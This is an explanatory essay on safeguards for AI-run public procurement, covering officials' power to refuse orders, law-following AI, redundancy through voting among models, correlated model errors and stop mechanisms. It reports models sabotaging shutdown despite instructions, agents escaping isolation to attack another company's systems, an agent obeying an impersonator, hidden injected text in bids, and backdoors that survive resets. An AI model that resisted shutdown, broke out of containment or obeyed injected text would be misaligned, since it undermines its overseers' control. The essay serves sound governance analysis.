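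Refusal in Seoul was patchy and worked mainly by causing delay, which seems to have been enough because the Assembly needed only a few hours. An older case that Davidson and colleagues cite is less encouraging. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and the deputy attorney general both refused and left office, but the next official in line carried out the order. Their refusal still caused a public outcry, and Nixon soon had to accept a new prosecutor.

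### Could AI replace the people who might refuse?

The argument about soldiers is still about the future. Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses the best human experts and robots that can fully replace troops. Neither the Emirati nor the Albanian programme involves such AI or robots.

But a government can audit its opponents without robot soldiers. Many governments have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers selectively. A tax agency that could once examine a few hundred companies a year could examine every company that supports the opposition. Davidson and colleagues are especially worried about automation in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

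They don't expect AI to be blindly loyal to leaders by default, and they think there will be pressure to make it follow the law. But they worry that leaders will push for loyalty instead, especially in a crisis. In one of their scenarios, a military trains its AI to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. The technology doesn't make that outcome inevitable, so the argument is best read as a warning about what governments might choose. It is more convincing about slow abuses inside an administration than about a sudden coup, because slow abuses need only the kind of system some governments are already building.

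### Sites of resistance

Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* that liberal democracy depends on friction. Officials argue with one another, talk back to their superiors and delay decisions they oppose, which slows hasty or tyrannical uses of power. Livermore thinks that even a well-designed system run by an honest government could remove too much of this resistance.

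Livermore uses "algocracy" more narrowly than Danaher does, for systems in which algorithms support institutions that people still run. In an "algoarchy", by contrast, the places where people could resist are gone, and orders flow from the top without interruption. Keeping a human in the loop does not prevent this, because, Livermore writes, "a legion of isolated workers in cubicles clicking 'approve'" would have only formal control.

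The tender office shows why it matters that reviewers are isolated from one another. A reviewer who sees one opposition donor lose by three points has no reason to object. Five reviewers who compared their cases might notice that all the surprising losers had given money to the same party. Livermore offers no experiment to support this claim, but auditors can likewise learn more from a pattern of disagreements than from any single case.

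Livermore is fairly relaxed about automating procurement itself, and accepts that it may be defensible in a country with Albania's record of corruption, but warns that it could lock in the governing coalition. Officials sometimes direct contracts to newer communities to bring them into politics, and an algorithm that stops favouritism might stop this too. That is a weak reason to keep officials' discretion, since a losing bidder could hardly tell the practice from favouritism. If a country wants to help such communities, its legislature can write a preference into the criteria, where everyone can see it.

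### The case against letting officials refuse

Citizens elect a government to carry out a programme, but they do not choose the officials who might block it. Suppose a new government in the hypothetical country passes a law that extends housing benefit to refugees, and officials who dislike refugees leave the applications at the bottom of the pile. They are dragging their feet just as Livermore describes, but here they are defeating a lawful policy and hurting the people it was meant to help. Kentucky's judges were free to depart from official advice, and the way they used that freedom brought back a racial disparity. Even Won, who calls the Korean officers heroes, thinks it is undesirable in normal times for lower officials to question their orders.

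Officials can also use the power to refuse to demand bribes. An official who can block company A's award can demand a payment to let it through, even if the AI chose company A fairly. Giving more officials a veto allows more of them to do this.

These are good reasons to keep the power narrow. An official could be allowed to refuse an order as unlawful, but not as unwise, and would have to give reasons publicly. The refusal would delay the decision until a court or an independent panel had reviewed it, and the official would have no say in who won instead. Officials could still use the threat of refusal to extort bidders, because delay costs a bidder money, but an official who had to defend every refusal in public couldn't do it often.

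Ryu's legal advice in Seoul would meet this standard, and Kim's demand to know the purpose of the flight might too. The soldiers who moved slowly would not, although the Constitutional Court gave them part of the credit. A rule that protects only open refusal would therefore miss some of what worked that night, but it is probably right for a tender office, where officials have days to write down their reasons and no armed superior is pressuring them.

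### Could the AI refuse unlawful orders itself?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) agrees that a workforce of imperfectly loyal people protects against tyranny, and proposes building some of that protection into AI. A law-following AI would serve the person or body it works for but refuse to break the law for them. The paper calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman".

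They illustrate the danger with a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine as punishment for disrespect, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI running the prison did the same, the prisoner could not sue it, because the relevant law applies only to "persons", and in some states the prisoner could not sue the state either. The fear of prosecution or lawsuits that restrains human officials would not restrain an AI.

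Under the proposal, the AI would check its planned actions against a broad set of existing laws and consult human lawyers in hard cases. The law would impose duties on the AI directly without giving it a person's full rights, which Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, describes as legal actorship without legal personhood. An agent would have to reach a minimum score on a test of lawfulness before anyone could deploy it for high-risk government work. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, stress that an AI agent must obey the law even when someone instructs it not to.

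O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to a company's ethical rules because legislatures make the law and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. Their preference seems right for a governing AI, since the public has even less say over an AI company's values than over a clerk's.

A law-following AI could be very useful in the tender office. If an administrator told it to mark down companies that had supported the opposition, it would refuse on all 2,000 tenders, without worrying about its job. The administrator would then have to disguise the order, perhaps as a neutral-looking requirement that excludes those companies. An AI that looked only at the wording might see nothing illegal in it.

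Legal knowledge is no longer the main obstacle to making AI follow the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams. They find it harder to say how strictly an AI should obey the law, since people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support. They also ask whether an AI should follow a law's text or its purpose.

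That choice could decide the outcome of a crisis. Yoon's decree, issued as law, banned the National Assembly's activities. To refuse to enforce it, an AI would have had to conclude that the decree was invalid because there was no real emergency. Ryu reached that conclusion. But Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems will by default know less about their situation than people do, and that a leader could give them false reports. Requiring the AI to accept an official committee's reading of the law would not solve the problem, because the committee could then use the AI to take power itself.

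The protection fails completely if someone removes the AI's tendency to refuse, which anyone who can retrain or replace the model can do. Tests of lawfulness might also miss a hidden loyalty. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods give no strong guarantee of lawful behaviour even when nobody is trying to subvert them. Every copy of the model would share the same flaw, whereas a hundred officials probably would not. A law-following AI is therefore a good second safeguard against a dishonest boss, but a poor substitute for officials who can refuse.

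### What officials need in order to refuse

The tender office could recover much of the lost protection by showing all 20 reviewers every change to the AI's instructions. If each reviewer had a one-in-20 chance of refusing and speaking out, the chance that at least one would do so would rise from about 10 per cent to about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). But the reviewers would also need to understand what each change would do. A requirement for a certain certificate can look harmless to someone who doesn't know which companies lack it. The office could run each proposed change on last month's bids and show reviewers which winners would have lost. Like Kim in the control room, they could then withhold approval until somebody explained why.

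The 64 per cent figure holds only if the reviewers decide independently. If all 20 owed their jobs to the same minister, they might all stay silent, and a minister who could choose the reviewers would choose obliging ones. Nixon needed only one official willing to sign. Reviewers should be able to talk to one another, as Livermore wants, but some should answer to a court, an audit office or the legislature.

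Protection from dismissal matters more in a tender office than it did in Seoul. The Assembly voted within three hours of the declaration, so Yoon had almost no time to replace the officers who had refused. A scheme to starve the opposition's donors of contracts could run for years, and the minister could replace reviewers who objected one at a time. The law may not help those reviewers much. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, but it is unclear how far civil servants may refuse.

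The AI also weakens the reviewers' position, because the office no longer needs them to get the work done. A walkout by a hundred officials would have stopped the tenders in the old office, but if the 20 reviewers walk out now, the minister can let the AI issue the contracts without them, unless the law makes an award invalid without a reviewer's signature.

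## Can other machines serve as the backup?

If the hypothetical country's AI stops, its 20 officials can settle only a fifth of the 2,000 tenders each month, and some officials may take bribes. Another machine could settle them all. The country could switch to a second supplier's model, or keep an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. It could go back to an earlier version of the AI or apply a simple published rule. It could also run several models all the time and settle each tender by a vote among them.

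| Backup | If the AI breaks down | If the supplier withdraws it | If someone has tampered with it | What the country loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier's model | Helps, unless both run in the same data centre | Helps, unless one order covers both suppliers | Helps, if the tampering affected only the first model | Consistency, since it may score the same bid differently |
| Local open-weight model | Helps, if its computers are somewhere else | Helps | Helps, unless the same administrators control both | Some accuracy, plus the cost of running it |
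| Earlier version | Helps, if an update caused the fault | Helps only if the country has its own copy | Helps, if it predates the tampering | Recent improvements and knowledge of new law |
| Published rule | Helps | Helps | Helps, because bidders can check the result | Any judgment of quality |
| Several models that vote | Helps, while most of them still run | Helps, if they have different suppliers | Helps, if most of them are untouched | Several times the running cost |

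A test of legal knowledge gives some idea of how much accuracy a country might lose by switching to a local backup. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The proprietary models averaged 80.4 per cent and the open-weight models 71.6 per cent. The best open-weight model scored 85.6 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model overall, so a government that chose its local backup carefully might lose about five percentage points. The models answered from memory, and the gap could be different for an AI that can consult the bids and the procurement law.

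Older versions may lack recent information. In the same test, only one of the 15 models correctly answered a question about a 2024 court ruling, probably because most had finished training too early to learn of it. An older version may also have security holes that the supplier has since closed, which someone could exploit in a downgrade attack.

The published rule could be that the cheapest bidder who meets a fixed list of requirements wins. A clerk with a spreadsheet can apply it, and any losing bidder can check the result. It also gives company B little reason to take the AI offline, since B would still have to offer the lowest price. But the 40 points for things other than price would disappear, and a careless builder could win the bridge contract by bidding low, so the rule works much better for buying desks than for building bridges. Whoever writes the requirements could also still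 rig the tender, as officials at Albania's AKSHI allegedly did by demanding a needless security clearance.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three systems each pick the wrong winner in 1 per cent of tenders, and their failures are independent. At least two must fail on the same tender to produce a wrong majority. If *p* is each system's failure rate, the chance of this is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

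With *p* = 0.01, the result is about 0.03 per cent. At 2,000 awards a month, a single system would get 240 wrong in a year, compared with about seven for the three together.

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once. Suppose a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that affects all three. That cause alone produces a wrong majority in 0.1 per cent of tenders. The remaining failures, at a rate of 0.9 per cent per system, add about 0.02 percentage points, for a total of about 0.12 per cent. The country would get about 30 awards wrong a year, four times as many as before, even though each system is just as reliable.

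Adding more systems would barely help, because the 0.1 per cent remains however many vote. *Odds Law* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, and calculates that a thousand voters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent voters.

The formula counts any two failures as a wrong majority, but two failed systems might pick different companies. The vote would then have no winner, and somebody would have to look at the tender. That is much safer than a wrong answer that looks like a consensus, so it matters whether systems that fail together also give the same wrong answer.

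### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers had hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, their versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with students at two American universities. The students worked separately from one specification and wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random test cases.

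Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the tests. Given the programs' individual failure rates, we would expect only about 126 such tests if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Copying can't easily explain this, since programs from both universities shared faults. Some parts of the problem were hard. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders.

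Knight and Leveson concluded that multi-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless, and warned that the result might not apply to other programs. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs, experiments cannot establish that the versions fail independently.

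### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Language models seem to be less independent than those students' programs would suggest. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did the more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A government that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get two that make many of the same mistakes.

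Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of *φ*, the number is

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Nine models from seven model families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, such as whether one contradicted the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Adding similar models without limit would raise that number only to 2.6. Voting as a panel, the nine models were right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model and the roughly 94 per cent that nine independent voters should have reached. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas the expected rate for independent voters is 0.02 per cent. Asking the models to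 reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Other tests have found similar results. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found that five models searching for cryptographic software gave as much information as 1.6 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

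In the Colombian test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, six points below the best model. But the vote beat 11 of the 15, and a government may not know in advance which model is best for its tenders, so Manrique and colleagues are a little harsh in concluding that voting does not help.

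The tender office can at least avoid choosing by brand. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how different 38 models were by compressing their writing. Texts that take up much less space when compressed together than separately share many patterns. On separate tests, the pairs of models that differed most by this measure shared about half as many mistakes, after allowing for chance, as the most similar pairs. The overall relationship was fairly weak, so the office would do better to give candidate models the same invented bids and check which mistakes they share.

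### When one member sends false messages

Shared mistakes are less of a problem when the goal is to protect against tampering. An administrator who edits one model's instructions to favour company B doesn't change the others. Two honest models can outvote one corrupted model, and three can outvote two. But if the same administrator can edit all of them, the vote gives no protection, so a different body should control each model. The machine that counts the votes also needs protection, since whoever controls it can ignore the votes.

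The country could do without a central counter by having the machines exchange results and work out the winner among themselves. A corrupted machine might then tell one neighbour that company A won and another that B did. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, studied this difficulty through a story about generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. Loyal generals must all follow the same plan, though some of the others are traitors. (The generals were originally Albanian, Lamport later recalled, because Albania was then so closed that nobody there seemed likely to object.)

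With three generals, a single traitor can prevent a solution. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". Either the commander gave two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. With four generals, each lieutenant can compare three reports and take the majority. In general, coping with *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals, so a system needs four machines to tolerate one faulty machine and seven to tolerate two.

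This applies to messages that a sender can alter freely. If every general signs each order and nobody can forge a signature, a commander who gives two different orders can be caught, because both carry his signature. Loyal generals can then agree no matter how many traitors there are. The tender office should therefore have each machine sign its results, but the signatures only ensure that the uncorrupted machines agree on what the others reported. Company B can still win if most of the models are corrupted.

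A less expensive way to use redundancy is to stop the process when the machines disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if their results differed. The tender office could hold any award on which two separately controlled models disagree. If uncorrupted models disagreed on 5 per cent of the 2,000 tenders each month, officials would have about 100 to decide. If someone tampered with one model to change another 20 awards, most of those would be held too. Six officials could evaluate 120 tenders in full at the old pace, which is a much better use of their time than glancing at all 2,000.

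### One cause, several failures

Two models that agree may both be wrong, and two that run separately may both stop. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. AI systems from different suppliers can have several such causes in common:

- **Training data.** Developers collect much of the same public text, including any poisoned documents in it. Spiro adds that similar training on people's feedback and similar designs may also make models err alike.
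- **Cloud provider.** Two suppliers may rent servers from the same company, so one outage stops both.
- **Chips.** A security flaw in a widely used chip could expose every model that runs on it, and a shortage or export ban could stop a government replacing the hardware.
- **Law.** The American order of June 2026 named one company's models, but a broader order could cover every supplier in the country.
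- **The bid and the records.** All the models read the same document from company B and may consult the same register.

The last of these is the hardest to fix by buying more machines. Lamport and colleagues point out that their method only ensures that every processor uses the same input, which may still be meaningless. They suggest using several sources for an important input, such as several radars in a missile defence system. The tender office could do the same by calling a bidder's former clients as well as checking the register.

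Hidden instructions in a bid are a slightly different case, because a sentence that fools one model may not fool another. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that committees of models have resisted such attacks better than single models, but that the members are not fully independent because their training data overlaps. A determined bidder could also test its hidden text on every popular model before submitting it.

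### Are people useful because they fail differently?

White text on a white page has no effect on an official who reads the printed bid. This suggests that people can be a useful backup even if they aren't better than the AI.

Suppose the AI gets 100 of the month's 2,000 awards wrong. A second model also gets 100 wrong, and 70 of them are the same ones. A fully staffed office would get 300 wrong, but only 60 of those would match the AI's mistakes. The second model is clearly the better replacement during an outage, because it makes a third as many mistakes as the office. As a check on the AI, the office would catch 40 of its mistakes, compared with 30 for the second model. But the office would also object to 240 awards that the AI got right, compared with 30 for the second model, so its objections are useful only if somebody can work out which ones are right.

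Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's plan was safe. Groups of three people working without AI were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and a leading model was right 65.3 per cent of the time. The errors of two models were more closely correlated (0.60) than those of people and models (0.41). Somebody who always knew whether to trust the people or the model would have been right 78 per cent of the time, but none of the automatic methods tested for choosing between them worked reliably. Even the best methods did slightly worse on average than always using whichever source was better overall.

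Combining people and AI models has worked in medical diagnosis. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with five models on 2,133 written cases. Four of the models beat the average doctor. Yet when a model missed the correct diagnosis entirely, an individual doctor listed it 30 to 38 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding doctors improved even the combined answer of all five models. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so doctors may add less to newer ones. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) also found that mixed groups did better than people or models alone.

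People and models are not fully independent either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that their forecasting errors are correlated, quite strongly in one set of questions. Models learn from human writing and may pick up human biases from it. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the panel of models. But Kohli's test treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so it could not detect mistakes that most people share.

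The advantage shrinks when people use AI to form their opinions. Shi and colleagues found that, on questions the model got wrong, unaided groups were right about 37 per cent of the time. Groups that saw a list of the AI's suggested answers were right only 21 per cent of the time, and the drop was almost the same with a second kind of help. Both kinds made people more accurate on questions the model got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The comparison was observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the drop. With a drop of that size, an agency would lose about two-fifths of the corrections it kept its officials to make.

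Showing officials the result of a machine vote could make this worse. In an experiment described in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people relied more on AI advice when several AIs agreed. Since models often agree on the same wrong answer, officials would be most likely to defer to the models when their own judgment was most needed.

Officials also make an award harder to rig if they score the bids before seeing any model's answer. Company B might have a 10 per cent chance of fooling the AI and a separate 10 per cent chance of finding a corrupt official. If both must choose B independently, its chance of rigging the award is 1 per cent. If the official follows the AI, B needs only to fool the AI, and its chance rises to 10 per cent.

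## Does protection against attack make it harder to stop or correct?

Most of the defences against company B also hinder people who have good reasons to intervene. If the hypothetical country runs copies of its AI in several cities, signs every version and makes several people approve each change, an intruder will struggle to alter or stop it, but so will a court that finds its awards unlawful or a new government that voters elected to change it. An off switch would help the court and the government, but it would also give company B a target, since anyone who controls the switch can force the tenders back to the officials.

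Attackers have targeted safety equipment before. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes Triton, malicious software designed to reprogram the controllers that bring a plant to a safe halt. Investigators found it in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, only because it had shut the plant down by accident.

Hiding a stop switch from attackers can also hide it from people who need it. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

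### An institution that could last a million years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, take protection to its limit. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues the same goal for millions of years:

1. An AI can store a complicated goal in far more detail than a written constitution can, because people can ask it how the goal applies to a new case.
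2. Digital copies in many places can preserve that AI exactly.
3. Other AI systems can do all the institution's work, and regular checks can keep them loyal to the goal.
4. If the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power, nobody on Earth can overthrow it.

The second step relies on error correction, in which the institution trusts whatever most copies of its data agree on. The arithmetic is the same as for a vote among AI systems, and adding copies quickly reduces the risk of error. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that most are wrong is 0.001 per cent with five copies and 0.00003 per cent with seven. Repeating each stage of a calculation on separate machines protects it in a similar way. A calculation of *w* steps then takes a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*, so the protection remains practical even for enormous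 calculations.

Error correction protects stored data, but an AI also has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting AI systems to a state that the institution has thoroughly tested. Copies that have learned less could supervise those that have learned more, and testers could put a system through simulated crises that it can't tell from real ones. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies, give each a different summary of the facts and compare their answers. It could also refuse to consider any argument that seemed to change its systems' minds.

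Past regimes lacked these options. Their leaders died, foreign armies invaded, or their own soldiers let a coup succeed. An institution staffed by loyal AI would have no soldiers or officials who might refuse an order, as some did in Seoul.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it. They are most confident that one could last a few million years on Earth, because it could do so by allowing no change at all. They think it is more likely than not that one could last even a trillion years, unless it meets aliens.

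Finnveden and colleagues assume that engineers can make AI reliably pursue a chosen goal, which nobody yet knows how to do. If this fails, they expect AI with the wrong goals to end up in control, rather than a return to ordinary human politics. They also assume a worldwide dominance that no government has. Their calculation about copies holds only if the copies fail independently. Among threats from hostile people, they are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack might do worldwide damage if power were that centralised.

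A more immediate problem is that resets and loyalty checks, like signed versions of a model, protect whatever was there at the start, including any backdoor.

Finnveden and colleagues see such stability as both a danger and a benefit. An institution with bad or inflexible values could do permanent harm. But the same methods could preserve human rights, liberal democracy or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, and the world may need some stability to prevent anyone from locking in bad values later. They suggest it might be good for an institution to resist all change except through a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. That seems the right aim for a governing AI too, though attackers would then focus on manipulating the vote or forging its result.

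### Why a capable AI might resist or accept a stop

A switched-off AI can't achieve its goal, whatever the goal is, so a capable AI may have a reason to avoid being stopped. This is central to the shutdown problem, which Elliott Thornley has analysed using decision theory. According to Perez's summary, Thornley proves three theorems showing that agents meeting fairly modest conditions of rational choice will often try to stop people pressing a shutdown button, or get them to press it, even when the agents lose something by doing so. Some useful qualities, such as patience, can make this worse, because a patient agent cares more about what it could do later if it kept running.

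An AI can also have a reason to let people stop it. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2017, an AI can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. Suppose the tender AI thinks an award has a 60 per cent chance of gaining the public $10 million and a 40 per cent chance of losing it $10 million. Making the award would gain the public $2 million on average. Letting a person decide would gain $6 million on average if that person knows which awards are bad and blocks them.

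That advantage disappears if the person decides wrongly 40 per cent of the time, or if the AI is very confident. If the AI is 95 per cent sure that the award is good, acting alone gains $9 million on average, while deferring to a person who is right 90 per cent of the time gains $8.5 million. An AI that knows criminals sometimes steal stop keys therefore has a reason to doubt even a genuine order to stop.

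Experiments have produced resistance of this kind. Perez cites a study by Schlatter and colleagues that ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, including GPT-5. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, despite being told to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction from the user's message to the standing instructions made most models more likely to resist. These situations were artificial. In a test built from realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate was about 16 per cent.

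Too much obedience is also dangerous. In another case Perez describes, a stranger changed their display name to match that of an AI agent's owner. The agent followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator privileges.

Perez therefore wants separate software, which the agent cannot alter, to check who sent a stop order and then carry it out, so that the decision is not left to the agent. A model only produces text, which an ordinary program turns into actions using passwords and digital keys, so cancelling those keys blocks the actions whatever the model writes.

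This is more promising than telling a model to obey, but it fails if the agent can find another way to act. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test with reduced safeguards, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out onto the open internet. Of these, 700 attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face's own defences stopped the intrusion before anyone there knew where it came from.

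### Overseers who cannot judge the system

Stopping a governing AI may be harder still if it is much more capable than the people overseeing it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines a superintelligence with authority over one limited area, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions could suspend or dissolve its role, and would have to renew its authority periodically. Rost assumes the system at least tries to do its job.

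Even so, Rost finds a paradox in the system's corrigibility (its acceptance of correction and shutdown), because the system would have to accept limits it could overcome. Rost compares the system to a Roman dictator, who received full authority in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in 16 days and resigned. Rost argues that this arrangement worked because other Romans could monitor a dictator and punish one who stayed too long. Human overseers might be unable to monitor or punish a superintelligence.

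If the overseers can't judge a system's work, they can't question it usefully and won't know when to replace it, so several safeguards could fail together. A central bank may also explain its decisions poorly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint another. Rost adds that an institution must be able to use its override with the abilities it already has. A court, for example, should be able to switch off the tender AI without understanding how it scores steel.

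Finnveden and colleagues call their institution durable if it survives attacks and disasters. Rost uses "resilience" to mean that the rest of government can still function if the institution fails or people have to deactivate it. An AI with a thousand copies might be almost indestructible, yet leave a country helpless if voters decided to switch it off.

Rost (2026) thinks institutional design could solve this problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates six existing ways of governing AI and finds that corrigibility and resilience depend more on good design than legitimacy does. For instance, Rost rates American sentencing software "adequate" on both, because courts can restrict or replace a simple statistical tool and different states use different ones. Rost made all the ratings alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The arrangements for the most capable systems were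 also among the weakest in design, so the comparison can't show whether capability or weak design causes the trouble.

### What it takes to stop something

Perez argues that a kill switch is only one part of a stop, and analyses stopping along four dimensions. The table applies them to an escalator and to the tender AI:

| Dimension | What it asks | Escalator | Tender AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical affordances | What can people stop, and how safely? | A button halts the steps at once | Halting the model does not recall contracts it has sent |
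| Interruption authority | Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Whoever the law names, if it names anyone |
| Epistemic triggers | What evidence justifies a stop? | A visible accident | Perhaps a suspicious pattern of awards |
| Epistemic standing | Whose knowledge counts? | Any passer-by's | Auditors', and possibly losing bidders' |

Even a simple stop button can fail if nobody presses it. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without anyone pressing the marked button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped someone in July, it was stopped within about two minutes.

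Other machines are harder to stop safely. A chemical plant has to shut down in a set order, because a sudden halt can release the heat and pressure inside its equipment. On a railway, stopping one train endangers the trains behind it unless someone warns their drivers. Perez thinks AI agents can pose both of these difficulties and a new one, because an agent may act to prevent the stop.

People can also stop an agent in at least six places: the model, its connections to other services, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control these, and stopping one may leave the others running. For instance, if the country cut off its rented model, the program that sends award letters could still send the ones already waiting.

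### Four in five recorded incidents had no stop

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses run by a non-profit group, to see how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The database held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. Perez set aside 80 for developing the method and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, or about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system.

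Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified every incident without seeing the other's answers. They agreed 80 per cent of the time on what, if anything, had stopped the system, but only 60 per cent of the time on whether a stop would have been possible. Perez settled some disagreements personally and the rest using rules registered in advance. Under those rules, the remaining doubtful cases were counted against Perez's argument. Counting them the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86 per cent.

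Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical mechanism inside the system, which is what people usually mean by a kill switch. In the other 209, a company withdrew its product, an agency or court ordered a halt, or a platform or cloud provider cut the system off.

The study found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle, so the 80 per cent figure doesn't mean that most harmful AI is impossible to stop. Some harms were over too quickly for anyone to intervene. When a security robot hit a child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but the study didn't count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. The database also probably misses many successful stops, since people rarely report a harm that someone prevented.

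Of the 972 incidents in which no stop was used, 340 had one that someone could have used. The other 632 had no stop, although one was possible. Perez classed the missing element as legal or institutional in 506 of these and as technical in 126. For AI agents, however, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases.

In 331 of the 506 cases, Claude cited Perez's rule that harms from AI-generated material spread on platforms, such as deepfakes, count as legal gaps. The total is therefore a weak guide to government systems. A better example is COMPAS, the software behind the risk score in the Wisconsin sentencing case. People had documented its errors and racial disparities for years, but courts declined to halt it and nobody else stopped it.

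People stopped 32 per cent of the agents in the study, compared with 18 per cent of the least autonomous systems. Perez can't say why, and the two models often rated a system's autonomy differently. A system resisted being stopped in only two incidents. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco. The other, the Grok episode of May 2025, is a doubtful example because xAI blamed an unauthorised edit by a person. Perez also re-examined 24 difficult cases that both models had classified the same way and changed the classification of five, so the models can both be wrong even when they agree.

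### What the law requires

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. They are the European Union's AI Act, two Chinese regulations, two South Korean laws, one Vietnamese law and one Californian law. Some are very narrow. California's law, for example, requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

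Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws provide a way to stop a system that is already running. The EU act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but gives no public authority the power to use it. An organisation must suspend a system it uses if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. It is unclear whether this power would cover a rigged bridge tender. Vietnam's law lets agencies require a suspension after a serious incident.

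None of the 40 fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what records to preserve or when the system may restart. They also give ordinary people little say. Under the EU act, authorities that receive a complaint only have to take it into account. A losing bidder might be the first to notice a problem but could not make anyone act on it.

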